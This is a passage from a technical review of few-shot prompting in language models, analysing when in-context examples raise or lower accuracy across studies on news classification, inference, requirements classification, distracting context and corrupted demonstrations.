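In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) found all four shapes, or close to them, on a single task. They asked five instruction-tuned models to sort 200 news articles from the AG News data set into four topics (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology). Each prompt had 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 examples. Google and OpenAI have not disclosed the sizes of Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini. The other three models are Meta's, including Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

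The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four topics, on a scale from 0 to 1. A topic's F1 combines the share of articles the model put in the topic that belong there and the share of articles belonging there that the model found. It is high only if both shares are high.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
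| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The small gains of Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini are within the noise. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles. The large changes in the Llama models are not sampling noise. The 95% interval for Llama 3.3 70B is 0.86 to 0.94 with no examples and 0.57 to 0.69 with two.

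Llama 3.1 8B became much more accurate with a single example. Dwivedi and Soni think the model could already tell the topics apart but needed an example to see how to answer. That would match the film-review results for Gemma 3 1B, which improved even when its single example had the wrong label. Their explanation for the collapse at eight examples, that the longer prompt overwhelmed the model's capacity, is less convincing because Llama 3.1 8B can take in 128,000 tokens at once and eight short news items come to well under 1,000.

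Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score of the five models without examples. Its score fell by 0.27 with two examples, then regained about half of that with more. Zhao and colleagues had already published a similar dip and recovery for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the same data set, although Dwivedi and Soni describe the pattern as new. Their 2026 result is unusual because it occurred in a large, recent model.

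They suggest that a few examples lead the 70-billion-parameter model to reason about the articles when it should just name the topic, but they did not test this. The limit of 20 tokens per answer also left the model little room to reason in writing.

### The parsing fault

These models write out their answers, so a program called a parser has to find the topic in the text. Dwivedi and Soni's original parser often failed on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, and each failure counted as a wrong answer. They then replaced the parser.

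| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the original parser could not read | 19.5% | 40.0% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| F1, original parser | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| F1, corrected parser | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

With five examples, the choice of parser changes the score by 0.53, about twice the largest genuine loss. It also moves the lowest point of the curve from five examples to two. Because parsing failed more often as the number of examples grew, the fault looked like over-prompting.

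Dwivedi and Soni report that the model answered in full sentences more often as the prompt grew, and that the original parser could not find a topic inside a sentence. The corrected parser searches the whole answer for any of the four topic names. But the code they published for the original parser also searches the whole answer, and it would have found "World" in the long sentence they quote as a typical failure. That sentence also appears to exceed the 20-token limit, which would have cut it off before the topic name. The parser that produced the failures probably accepted only exact matches to a topic name. The published code and the sample answer cannot both be right, so the cause of the fault is uncertain, though its size is clear.

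Prompts with one to three examples always left at least one of the four topics without an example, which could explain some of the remaining losses. The instruction did list all four topic names, and the 70-billion-parameter model did not restrict itself to the topics it had seen in the examples. If it had used only two of the four labels, its F1 on the other two would have been zero and its macro F1 could not have exceeded 0.5. It scored 0.64, but it may still have used the missing labels too rarely.

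The examples were also always in order of topic, which can cause recency bias towards the last topic in the list. Eight examples cover every topic but end with two of the same one, which might be why Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy collapsed at eight. Counting how often each model chose each topic at each step would test this, but Dwivedi and Soni published scores by topic only as averages over all six steps.

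Each count was tested with only one set of examples, so the confidence intervals reflect the choice of articles but not the choice of examples. Llama 4 Scout's zigzag could therefore come from a few unhelpful examples. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that different prompts may activate different parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which is possible but untested.

### What a single example can do

The effect of example choice is clearest when the prompt contains only one example. Schoch and Ji compared the accuracy of 100 one-example prompts with zero-shot accuracy for each model and data set. In nearly every pairing of model and data set, some examples raised accuracy a lot and others lowered it a lot. All the prompts for a data set used the same test questions, so differences between questions cannot explain the spread.

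In natural language inference, part of the effect comes from the example's label. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on MNLI, a data set where the answers "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" are equally common. Using ten random sets of examples, the study measured the share of each model's answers that would have to change for each answer to appear as often as it should. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.67.

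For Llama 3.1 8B, the mismatch was 0.14 without examples, 0.01 with one example labelled "entailment" and 0.30 with one labelled "neutral". For Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 0.26 without examples to 0.61 with one "neutral" example, so nearly all the model's answers were the same. Most models got their best one-shot score with an "entailment" example, but Mistral 7B showed no significant difference between labels.

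Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, had a deeper dip than Llama 3.3 70B. With one example, its MNLI predictions collapsed to a single answer, and its scores stayed very low up to five examples. At eight, its results varied widely between example sets, and at 15 it reached 80.7%, level with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Parsing errors cannot have caused the dip, because the study compared the probabilities of the three labels and did not use generated text. A missing label cannot be the whole cause either, because the prompts with three examples included one of each label. The same model did not collapse on QNLI, an inference data set with two labels.

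Good examples are hard to identify in advance. Schoch and Ji selected the ones that had appeared in the most accurate prompts for Llama 2 13B. These gave steadier results than random examples, whatever their order, but lower accuracy. Examples that resemble the test question are not always the best either. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026) used expressions in which addition comes before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20. Some models did better after seeing simple expressions than after seeing complex ones like those in the test.

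### Over-prompting

Over-prompting means adding so many examples that accuracy falls below its peak. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They asked seven instruction-tuned models to classify software requirements, with up to 160 examples in the prompt. Functional requirements describe what a program must do, and non-functional ones describe qualities such as speed or security.

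The table shows how accuracy on two data sets changed as the number of examples grew. PURE has 6,118 labelled sentences in two classes. PROMISE is smaller but has 12 classes because it divides the non-functional requirements further.

| Model | PURE, 2 classes | PROMISE, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | peak at about 5 to 20 examples, then a gradual fall | no significant fall |
| GPT-3.5 | peak at about 5 to 20, then a gradual fall | no significant fall |
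| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | plateau | notable gain between 120 and 160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | peak at about 5 to 20, then a gradual fall | steep fall |
| Mistral 7B | rises throughout | steady on common classes, but rises and falls on the average over all classes |
| Gemma 3 4B | peak at about 5 to 20, then a gradual fall | steep fall |
| Llama 3.2 3B | falls from the start | steep fall, worst beyond 80 |

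Tang and colleagues' curves don't support a clean threshold at 8 billion parameters, the size they suggest a model may need to use examples well. Mistral 7B is smaller than that and improved throughout on PURE, while GPT-4o declined there. The results do fit the weaker claim that smaller models are more prone to steep falls, since the three models that fell steeply on PROMISE all have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

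With more than 20 examples, Llama 3.2 3B lost accuracy because it either called every requirement functional or guessed. Even at its best setting in a two-class test on PROMISE, it recognised 98% of the functional requirements but only 24% of the others. In the 12-class test, it tended to give one requirement several labels. These are failures to use the answer set properly, much like the collapse of Phi-4-mini on MNLI. They are not direct evidence that the model understood the requirements less well.

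For these curves, Tang and colleagues chose the examples whose words best matched the test sentence and added the most similar ones first, so each further example tends to be less relevant than the ones before. The drops in accuracy could therefore reflect declining relevance as well as longer prompts. Experiments that add irrelevant text on purpose test this more directly.

The class labels also affect where accuracy peaks. Tang and colleagues relabelled PROMISE to follow the newest version of the international standard that defines the classes, and cut the number of classes from twelve to nine. All seven models then peaked with fewer examples. The researchers suggest that the new labels were closer to what the models already knew. If so, the examples had partly been teaching the models an outdated classification scheme, and fewer were needed with the new labels. The peaks could also have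 moved because there were fewer classes to illustrate.

In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on synthetic mathematics problems, with examples from the same collection, and ran each test 20 times. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. In all four, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as the number of examples grew. Mistral 7B had kept improving on PURE, so the shape of its curve depends on the task and the examples as well as on the model.

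Hu and colleagues also compared examples in the prompt with instruction tuning. Three examples worked as well as tuning on 5,000 problems. Tuning on more problems kept improving accuracy, while adding more examples to the prompt lowered it.

### Falls after hundreds of examples

The number of examples is a poor guide to the length of a prompt. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025), 1,000 MNLI examples take up about 45,000 tokens, while 150 examples from a set of reasoning tasks take up about 70,000. At 45 tokens each, the five examples with which Phi-4-mini still failed add only about 225 tokens, so length cannot plausibly explain such an early fall in accuracy. More likely causes are those already seen in the short prompts, such as a missing label, a bias towards one answer or a change in the format of the answer.

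Prompt length is a much more plausible cause when accuracy falls after hundreds of examples. Hu and colleagues gave up to 1,300 mathematics examples to versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B built for prompts of up to a million tokens. Both models' accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, though the 14B model remained more accurate. They suggest that so many examples may exceed what the models' attention can handle, but they did not test this by examining the models' internals.

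Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell earlier in the arithmetic test. It rose from 18.4% without examples to 32.7% with 64, then dropped sharply somewhere between 128 and 256. The model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, was too small for 512 examples, so the prompt with 256 must have filled roughly half the window or more. The Qwen2.5 models of 3 billion parameters and above, which had room for all 512, showed no comparable drop. Llama 3 8B was also unusually sensitive to the wording of the instructions. Across four versions of the prompt, its scores had a standard deviation of 9 to 14 points, compared with at most 6 for any other model in the test.

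Long prompts can also make a model more likely to answer in the wrong format. Honda and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on school mathematics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was lower with hundreds of examples than with eight. They found more format errors in the answers to long prompts, and they consider these errors part of the cause. As with the AG News parser, some of the fall comes from answers that the scoring program could not accept, whether or not the solution was right.

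Honda and colleagues also ran Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same benchmarks, and the results are close to flat.

| Benchmark | Test questions | 8 examples | 250 or 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 100 | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 500 | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 198 | 57.1% | 56.7% |

The 4-point drop on MATH500 is the only sizeable change, but it is little more than one standard error with 100 questions. Honda and colleagues reported format errors for GPT-4.1 but not for Gemini.

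On eight other reasoning tasks, GPT-4.1's average accuracy rose from 87.1% with eight examples to 91.0% with 100 or 150. The tasks included sorting words alphabetically, recognising a shape from drawing instructions, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Honda and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial run with many examples beat one with eight by more than a percentage point, so the average overstates the benefit for reasoning tasks in general. They suggest that the academic benchmarks test knowledge GPT-4.1 already has, while the other tasks have their own patterns that a model can learn from more examples.

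### Falls in large models

Large models can also lose accuracy as examples are added. In the AG News table, the model with 70 billion parameters had the largest loss apart from the collapse of Llama 3.1 8B at eight examples. GPT-4o declined on PURE, and GPT-4.1 lost accuracy with hundreds of examples. Small models don't always get worse, either. Llama 3.2 3B declined on software requirements but improved with more examples on SciTail, a set of science inference questions. Its best accuracy on SciTail was still only 61.4%, less than the 63.3% it would have scored by always answering "neutral".

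Model size does seem to matter when the examples are complicated. Hu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models play board and card games against a fixed opponent, with or without records of three of their own earlier games in the prompt. The records generally lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate in all six games, for example from 45% to 20% in the strategy game Stratego. They raised the 32-billion-parameter model's win rate from 60% to 80% in Stratego and from 60% to 90% in a bluffing game.

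Each of these win rates comes from only 20 matches, so the standard error of a single difference is about 13 or 14 points and most of the individual changes could be chance. The consistent direction of the changes across games is better evidence. A game record is also longer than a solved exam question and may show a losing strategy, so a model has to work out which moves are worth copying.

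## Experiments that test whether extra context acts as noise

Examples sometimes lower accuracy, and a common explanation is that extra context acts as noise, which can mean three things. If the length of the prompt causes the harm, meaningless text of the same length should lower accuracy as much as examples do. If irrelevant content distracts the model, an unrelated sentence should lower accuracy even in a short prompt. If some examples mislead the model, the harm should depend on what they contain.

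### Replacing the examples with random text

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested the effect of length by looking inside the models. Its 12 open-weight models have 7 to 70 billion parameters, so none is small by the survey's definition. They sorted 204 Ukrainian news texts by topic and predicted the outcomes of 196 Ukrainian court cases, with seven labels to choose from in each task. Two models gave invalid answers. Among the other ten, examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on news and 3.4 points on court cases. Only Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy on both tasks, by 2.5 points on news and 1.0 on court cases.

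One explanation for such losses is that examples push the model's internal state away from the right answer. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at one of its layers. Ovcharov compared the hidden state at the point where the model answers, with and without examples:

representation shift = 1 − cos(state without examples, state with examples)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a shift of 0 means that the examples left the direction unchanged. But the few-shot prompts in this study were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones, and length alone could change the state. The random-text control therefore replaces the examples with random tokens of the same total length and measures the shift again. Subtracting this second shift from the shift with examples leaves the part due to the examples' content, which Ovcharov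 calls the content delta.

The table gives the news results for the ten models with valid answers. The share is the shift with random text divided by the shift with examples.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot gain | Shift, examples | Shift, random text | Share | Content delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 33.3 | +23.5 | 0.610 | 0.087 | 14% | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9 | +47.5 | 0.451 | 0.205 | 45% | 0.246 |
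| Falcon3 7B | 28.9 | +29.4 | 0.327 | 0.103 | 31% | 0.224 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 | +37.3 | 0.325 | 0.106 | 33% | 0.219 |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0 | +26.0 | 0.277 | 0.064 | 23% | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.4 | +26.0 | 0.219 | 0.047 | 21% | 0.172 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0 | +35.0 | 0.201 | 0.033 | 16% | 0.168 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8 | +14.7 | 0.157 | 0.017 | 11% | 0.139 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9 | +2.5 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 13% | 0.096 |
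| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 | −2.5 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 79% | 0.067 |

The paper's abstract gives length's share of the shift as 40% to 79%, and its introduction gives 14% to 79%. The published figures give 11% to 79% across all 12 models, with a median of about 22%. The share exceeds 40% only in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 14B (one of the two models with invalid answers). So in most of the models, the content of the examples caused most of the shift.

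Ovcharov found that the total shift did not predict few-shot gain, citing r = 0.20, which matches the value for court cases. The table gives r = 0.37 for news, which is also too weak to distinguish from zero with ten models. Neither value supports the idea that a larger shift means more harm, which would produce a negative correlation.

Models with a larger content delta tended to gain more on news (ρ = 0.65, p = 0.043). ρ is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the distances between them. On court cases the correlation was 0.59 (p = 0.074). Ovcharov reports that leaving out Granite weakens the news correlation to 0.50, but the published figures give 0.86 without Granite and 0.51 without Llama 3.3 70B. The result therefore depends heavily on the one model that got worse.

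A simpler possible explanation for the correlation is that the content delta mostly measures how much a model still had to learn about the task or the answer format. Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without examples, about half of what guessing would give, which suggests that it did not know what kind of answer the task required. In general, models with lower zero-shot accuracy had larger content deltas (ρ = −0.83 in the table), and a model that starts low also has more room to gain.

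To test whether the examples caused the loss of accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B, Ovcharov blocked the final token's attention to them at every layer. Accuracy rose from 55.9% (114 of 204 questions) to 59.3% (121), compared with 58.3% (119) without examples. Ovcharov concludes that the content of the examples harmed the model and that the longer prompt slightly helped it. The seven-question gain is distinguishable from chance only if no more than about 13 answers changed in total, and the paper does not report how many did. The two-question lead over the score without examples could easily be due to chance.

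The experiment also covers only one model, which Ovcharov compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit the available hardware, and the compression itself might have caused the harm. The block applied only to the final token, so the question's tokens could still take in information from the examples and pass it on to the final token.

### Long prompts without competing statements

A more direct test of length adds text unrelated to the question. Liu (2026) did this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* with five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. The rest of the prompt was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or sentences of the same form with codes for randomly chosen nouns.

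Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens when the filler was neutral, but was 11% to 21% at 8,000 tokens or more when the filler contained competing sentences. Most of the harm came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% without such a sentence and 25% to 52% with at least one.

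Sentences about other nouns, which did not contradict the answer, made little difference. These sentences are the closest match to ordinary in-context examples, which share the question's format but ask about something else. GPT-3's few-shot prompts also had to fit within 2,048 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to have caused its losses in accuracy. Length remains a plausible cause when accuracy falls after hundreds of examples.

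*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Across five models and tasks in mathematics, question answering and coding, performance dropped by 13.9% to 85% as prompts grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information. Some of its experiments hid the added text from the model's attention while leaving the positions of the other tokens unchanged. Liu repeated this on MMLU, where Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 11 to 18 points lower with 30,000 hidden tokens.

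But hiding text can itself lower accuracy. In the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that hidden text leaves in the numbering of positions, which models never encounter in training. Ovcharov's attention block leaves a similar but much shorter gap, so it does not exactly reproduce a prompt without examples.

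The length of added context can still affect accuracy on harder tasks. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Blank space did not cause such a drop at 2,000 tokens.

### Irrelevant sentences

Even a short irrelevant sentence can make the right answer less probable. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin". A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. If the other logits stay the same, lowering a word's logit by 1 divides its probability relative to every other word by about 2.7.

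| Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about France, in effect a one-shot prompt, helped. The longer sentence about computers hurt almost as much as the false statement about Munich.

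The researchers traced part of the harm to a few attention heads that shift some attention from the question to the irrelevant words, and so contribute less to the right answer. In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, blocking about ten heads from reading the added context recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting text on four tasks. Blocking about 20 heads, including some the models need to read useful context, recovered only 31%.

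Whether extra context hurts small models more than large ones depends on the kind of text. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah et al., 2026) measured how much a word's logit rises because it has just appeared in the prompt. The table shows this rise for a wrong answer and an unrelated word in the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models.

| Text before the question | 111M | 13B |
|---|---|---|
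| False statement about the answer | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| True statement about something related | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The related true statement is the closest to an in-context example. In the smallest model, it raised the logit of the wrong answer by 7.06 and that of the right answer by only 1.35. In the largest model, the increases were 3.90 and 3.34. A small model is therefore much more likely to copy the answer from the example. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that one example lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3.

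Larger models were more prone to copying random words, and the trend was the same but weaker with irrelevant sentences. Pythia models showed the same pattern. Copying random words therefore does not explain why the LAMBADA losses in these two families tend to shrink as models get larger.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the copying of whole sentences in model families ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and also found less copying in larger models. They report that "distraction" rose with size, but they measure this as the change in the probability of any answer other than the copied sentence. It can rise because the correct answer became more probable, so the result is not evidence that the context harms larger models more.

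Two studies that tested models with distracting text found that small models are more easily distracted. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unrelated documents, unrelated conversations or deliberately misleading text to 11 sets of questions. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally lost less accuracy, though the improvement nearly stopped beyond 8 billion. Two Qwen3 reasoning models scored almost equally on questions without added text, but unrelated documents lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 58.4 to 45.2 and the 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.8 to 49.9. Most of the added texts were more than 12,000 tokens long, far longer than a typical few-shot prompt.

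*The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that irrelevant passages distracted the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Qwen and Falcon more than the larger versions. Part of the difference may be that the smaller models follow instructions less well, since the 3-billion-parameter Falcon model often answered when it should have declined.

The trend reverses when the distracting text contains instructions. In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), larger Qwen3 models were more likely than smaller ones to follow instructions inside a reference text when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. In-context examples rarely contain such instructions, so the result is weak evidence about few-shot gain.

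### One wrong example among correct ones

In the label experiments, wrong answers often lowered accuracy only slightly because the models already knew the task. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used tasks that a model can solve only by learning from the examples. In one, the prompt contains equations such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and the model must work out whether the question mark means plus, minus or times. In the other, the model learns the meanings of invented words, such as "zandolex" for purple. They then made one example follow a different rule, such as "7 ? 2 = 5" among additions.

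The experiments covered four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without examples, the models scored 32% to 42% on the operator task, close to guessing among three operators. Four correct examples raised their scores to between 83% and 99%. Across both tasks, one corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 points on the operator task. Accuracy fell even when seven of eight examples were correct.

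When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3 4B used the corrupted example's operator in 81% of cases and Llama 3.2 3B in 71%. Only two wrong operators are available, so a random wrong choice would match the corrupted one about half the time. The models thus followed the bad example more often than they would have from confusion alone.

To see where this happens, Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each rule in the hidden states. Both the correct and the corrupted rule were present in the early and middle layers, but the models settled on an answer only in the late layers. The researchers identified two groups of attention heads that contribute to the errors. Heads in the early and middle layers attend too much to certain positions in the prompt, so a wrong example does more harm at those positions. Heads in the late layers shift their support towards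 the wrong rule.

Disabling five to ten of these heads improved accuracy by up to 11.1% in Llama 3.2 3B and 10.3% in Qwen3 0.6B, but by at most 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.9% in Qwen3 4B. These are relative improvements, so the gains in percentage points are smaller, and each figure is the best result from several settings.

Adding more correct examples did not always help either. Llama 3.2 3B scored 83% on the operator task with four correct examples, 69% with six and 75% with eight. The dip is uncertain because scores varied by up to 8 points between runs, but incorrect examples can't explain it, since there were none.

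### Correct examples that mislead

A correctly labeled example can still mislead a model. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, reworded film-review examples and updated their labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). As a control, they replaced the examples' sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east."

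The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary reviews. Every few-shot prompt contained 32 examples, and the last two columns show accuracy when the researchers changed all 32.

| Model | No examples | Original examples | Reworded examples | Neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
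| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
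| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Smaller models usually lost more accuracy than larger ones in the same family, but Llama 2 70B lost more than Llama 2 13B. Size did not predict the loss well across families, since Qwen2.5 3B lost 5 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 33. Neutral facts lowered accuracy by less than 5 points in every model except Llama 2 7B, so for most models the harm came from what the reworded examples suggested. The harm also required many reworded examples, because no model lost more than 5 points when the researchers reworded only half of them.

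A model that relies on individual words could learn from the reworded examples that "wonderful" signals a negative review. Qiu and colleagues therefore also tested the models on reworded reviews, where the same examples should help. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 48.0% with the original examples to 88.7% with the reworded ones. But accuracy fell from 46.1% to 28.8% for Gemma 4 2B and from 39.2% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5 2B, far below the 50% expected from guessing. These two models probably judged the reviews by their positive or negative words and missed the negation, even though every example contained one.

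On harder tasks, the researchers kept the examples' answers but added distracting details to the questions. For multi-step math problems, these details were irrelevant numbers. With 16 such examples, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B versions did not get worse.

Model size mattered less on the logic questions. With distracting facts in all eight examples, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% on the hardest questions and the 70-billion version fell from 75.0% to 69.7%, so each lost between 5 and 6 points. Gemma 4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B lost nothing. The two Llama models differed more in whether the examples still helped. The larger one remained 11 points above its zero-shot score of 58.3%, while the smaller one ended about a point below its zero-shot score of 53.0%.

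## Comparisons of models with different training: overfitting, distillation and instruction tuning

Irrelevant or misleading text can lower accuracy, but the examples given to LaMini in the survey were ordinary solved questions, and they helped nearly every other model. Lu and colleagues guessed that LaMini had overfitted its training data and that the extra examples added noise. Testing the overfitting part of this guess requires examining how LaMini was trained and comparing it with models trained differently.

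### What overfitting would predict

A model overfits when further training improves its fit to the training data but worsens its results on new data. For LaMini, this could mean that the model had memorised test questions or fitted too closely to one prompt format.

If LaMini had memorised test questions, its accuracy without examples would be inflated, because a bare question would match text from its training. Putting solved examples before the question would disrupt that match and lower accuracy towards the model's real ability. Rewording the questions would also lower accuracy. Neither change would cause this loss on benchmarks absent from the training data. Lu and colleagues seem to have this kind of overfitting in mind as a possible reason for the high scores of Microsoft's Phi models.

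If the model is instead used to a particular prompt format, its accuracy without examples could be normal, and accuracy would drop on any benchmark where adding examples makes the prompt depart from that format. The drop would shrink if developers also trained the model on prompts containing several solved examples.

### How LaMini learned

In *LaMini-LM*, Wu, Waheed and colleagues (2023) tuned the 774-million-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model family, on 2.58 million pairs of an instruction and a response. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote all the responses. Training a model on the output of a stronger one is called distillation. The models went through the pairs five times, with every instruction in the same text template.

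More than half of the instructions came directly from P3 and FLAN, two collections that turn existing research data sets into prompts, so some of them may closely resemble the benchmark questions. The table gives accuracy without in-context examples before and after instruction tuning.

| Benchmark | 774M, before → after | Change | 1.5B, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 31.2 → 37.0 | +5.8 | 32.0 → 39.8 | +7.8 |
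| ARC-Challenge | 25.1 → 30.6 | +5.5 | 28.5 → 35.8 | +7.3 |
| PIQA | 69.2 → 69.9 | +0.7 | 70.5 → 71.3 | +0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 45.3 → 43.5 | −1.8 | 50.9 → 48.3 | −2.6 |
| Average of 15 tasks | 51.4 → 60.8 | +9.4 | 53.0 → 63.0 | +10.0 |

These scores make large-scale memorisation unlikely, since a model that had memorised ARC-Challenge would score far above 35.8%. The larger model's average also rose with more tuning data, from 55.0% with a sample of 52,000 pairs to 63.0% with all 2.58 million. Textbook overfitting would have lowered accuracy on new questions, although some of the rise may come from the similarity between the benchmarks and the P3 and FLAN prompts.

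LaMini's training fits better with the explanation that the models had become used to one prompt format. Each training item was one instruction and one response, averaging 51 and 33 tokens respectively. Instructions in the FLAN part averaged 62 tokens, so probably only a minority, if any, contained several solved examples. Wu and colleagues warn that the models are not optimised for multi-turn conversations, and they tested them only without examples. The survey's description of its test does not mention the wrapper either, so LaMini may have faced an unfamiliar format in both conditions.

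The table also suggests that tuning had already provided much of the accuracy gain that examples usually bring. Tuning raised ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA scores by 5.5 to 7.8 points, whereas five examples raised the scores of the deduplicated Pythia models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters by 1.4 to 3.4 points on the same benchmarks. This could explain why LaMini gained nothing from examples, but not a loss of accuracy.

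### Does the prompt fit?

LaMini-GPT has a context window of only about 1,000 tokens, half that of the Pythia and OPT models, so five long examples and a test question may not fit. MMLU and BoolQ, two data sets in the survey, have long items. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a short encyclopedia passage. Lu and colleagues do not list the eight benchmarks of the example test in their text, so it is unclear whether the test included both data sets.

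A BoolQ item with a passage of about 100 words is roughly 150 tokens, so five examples and a question take about 900. The average prompt therefore fits, but one or two long passages would overflow the window. Most MMLU questions take perhaps 60 to 120 tokens with their four options, so six take 360 to 720. Law and history questions often include a passage, and six of these at 350 tokens each would need 2,100, about twice the window. Six ARC-Challenge questions need only about 250.

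Overflow is unlikely to explain the whole loss. Testing software commonly cuts the start of a prompt that is too long, so the model would lose an early example but keep the test question. If the other six benchmarks stayed flat, BoolQ and MMLU would each have to fall by 8 points to lower the average of all eight by 2 points.

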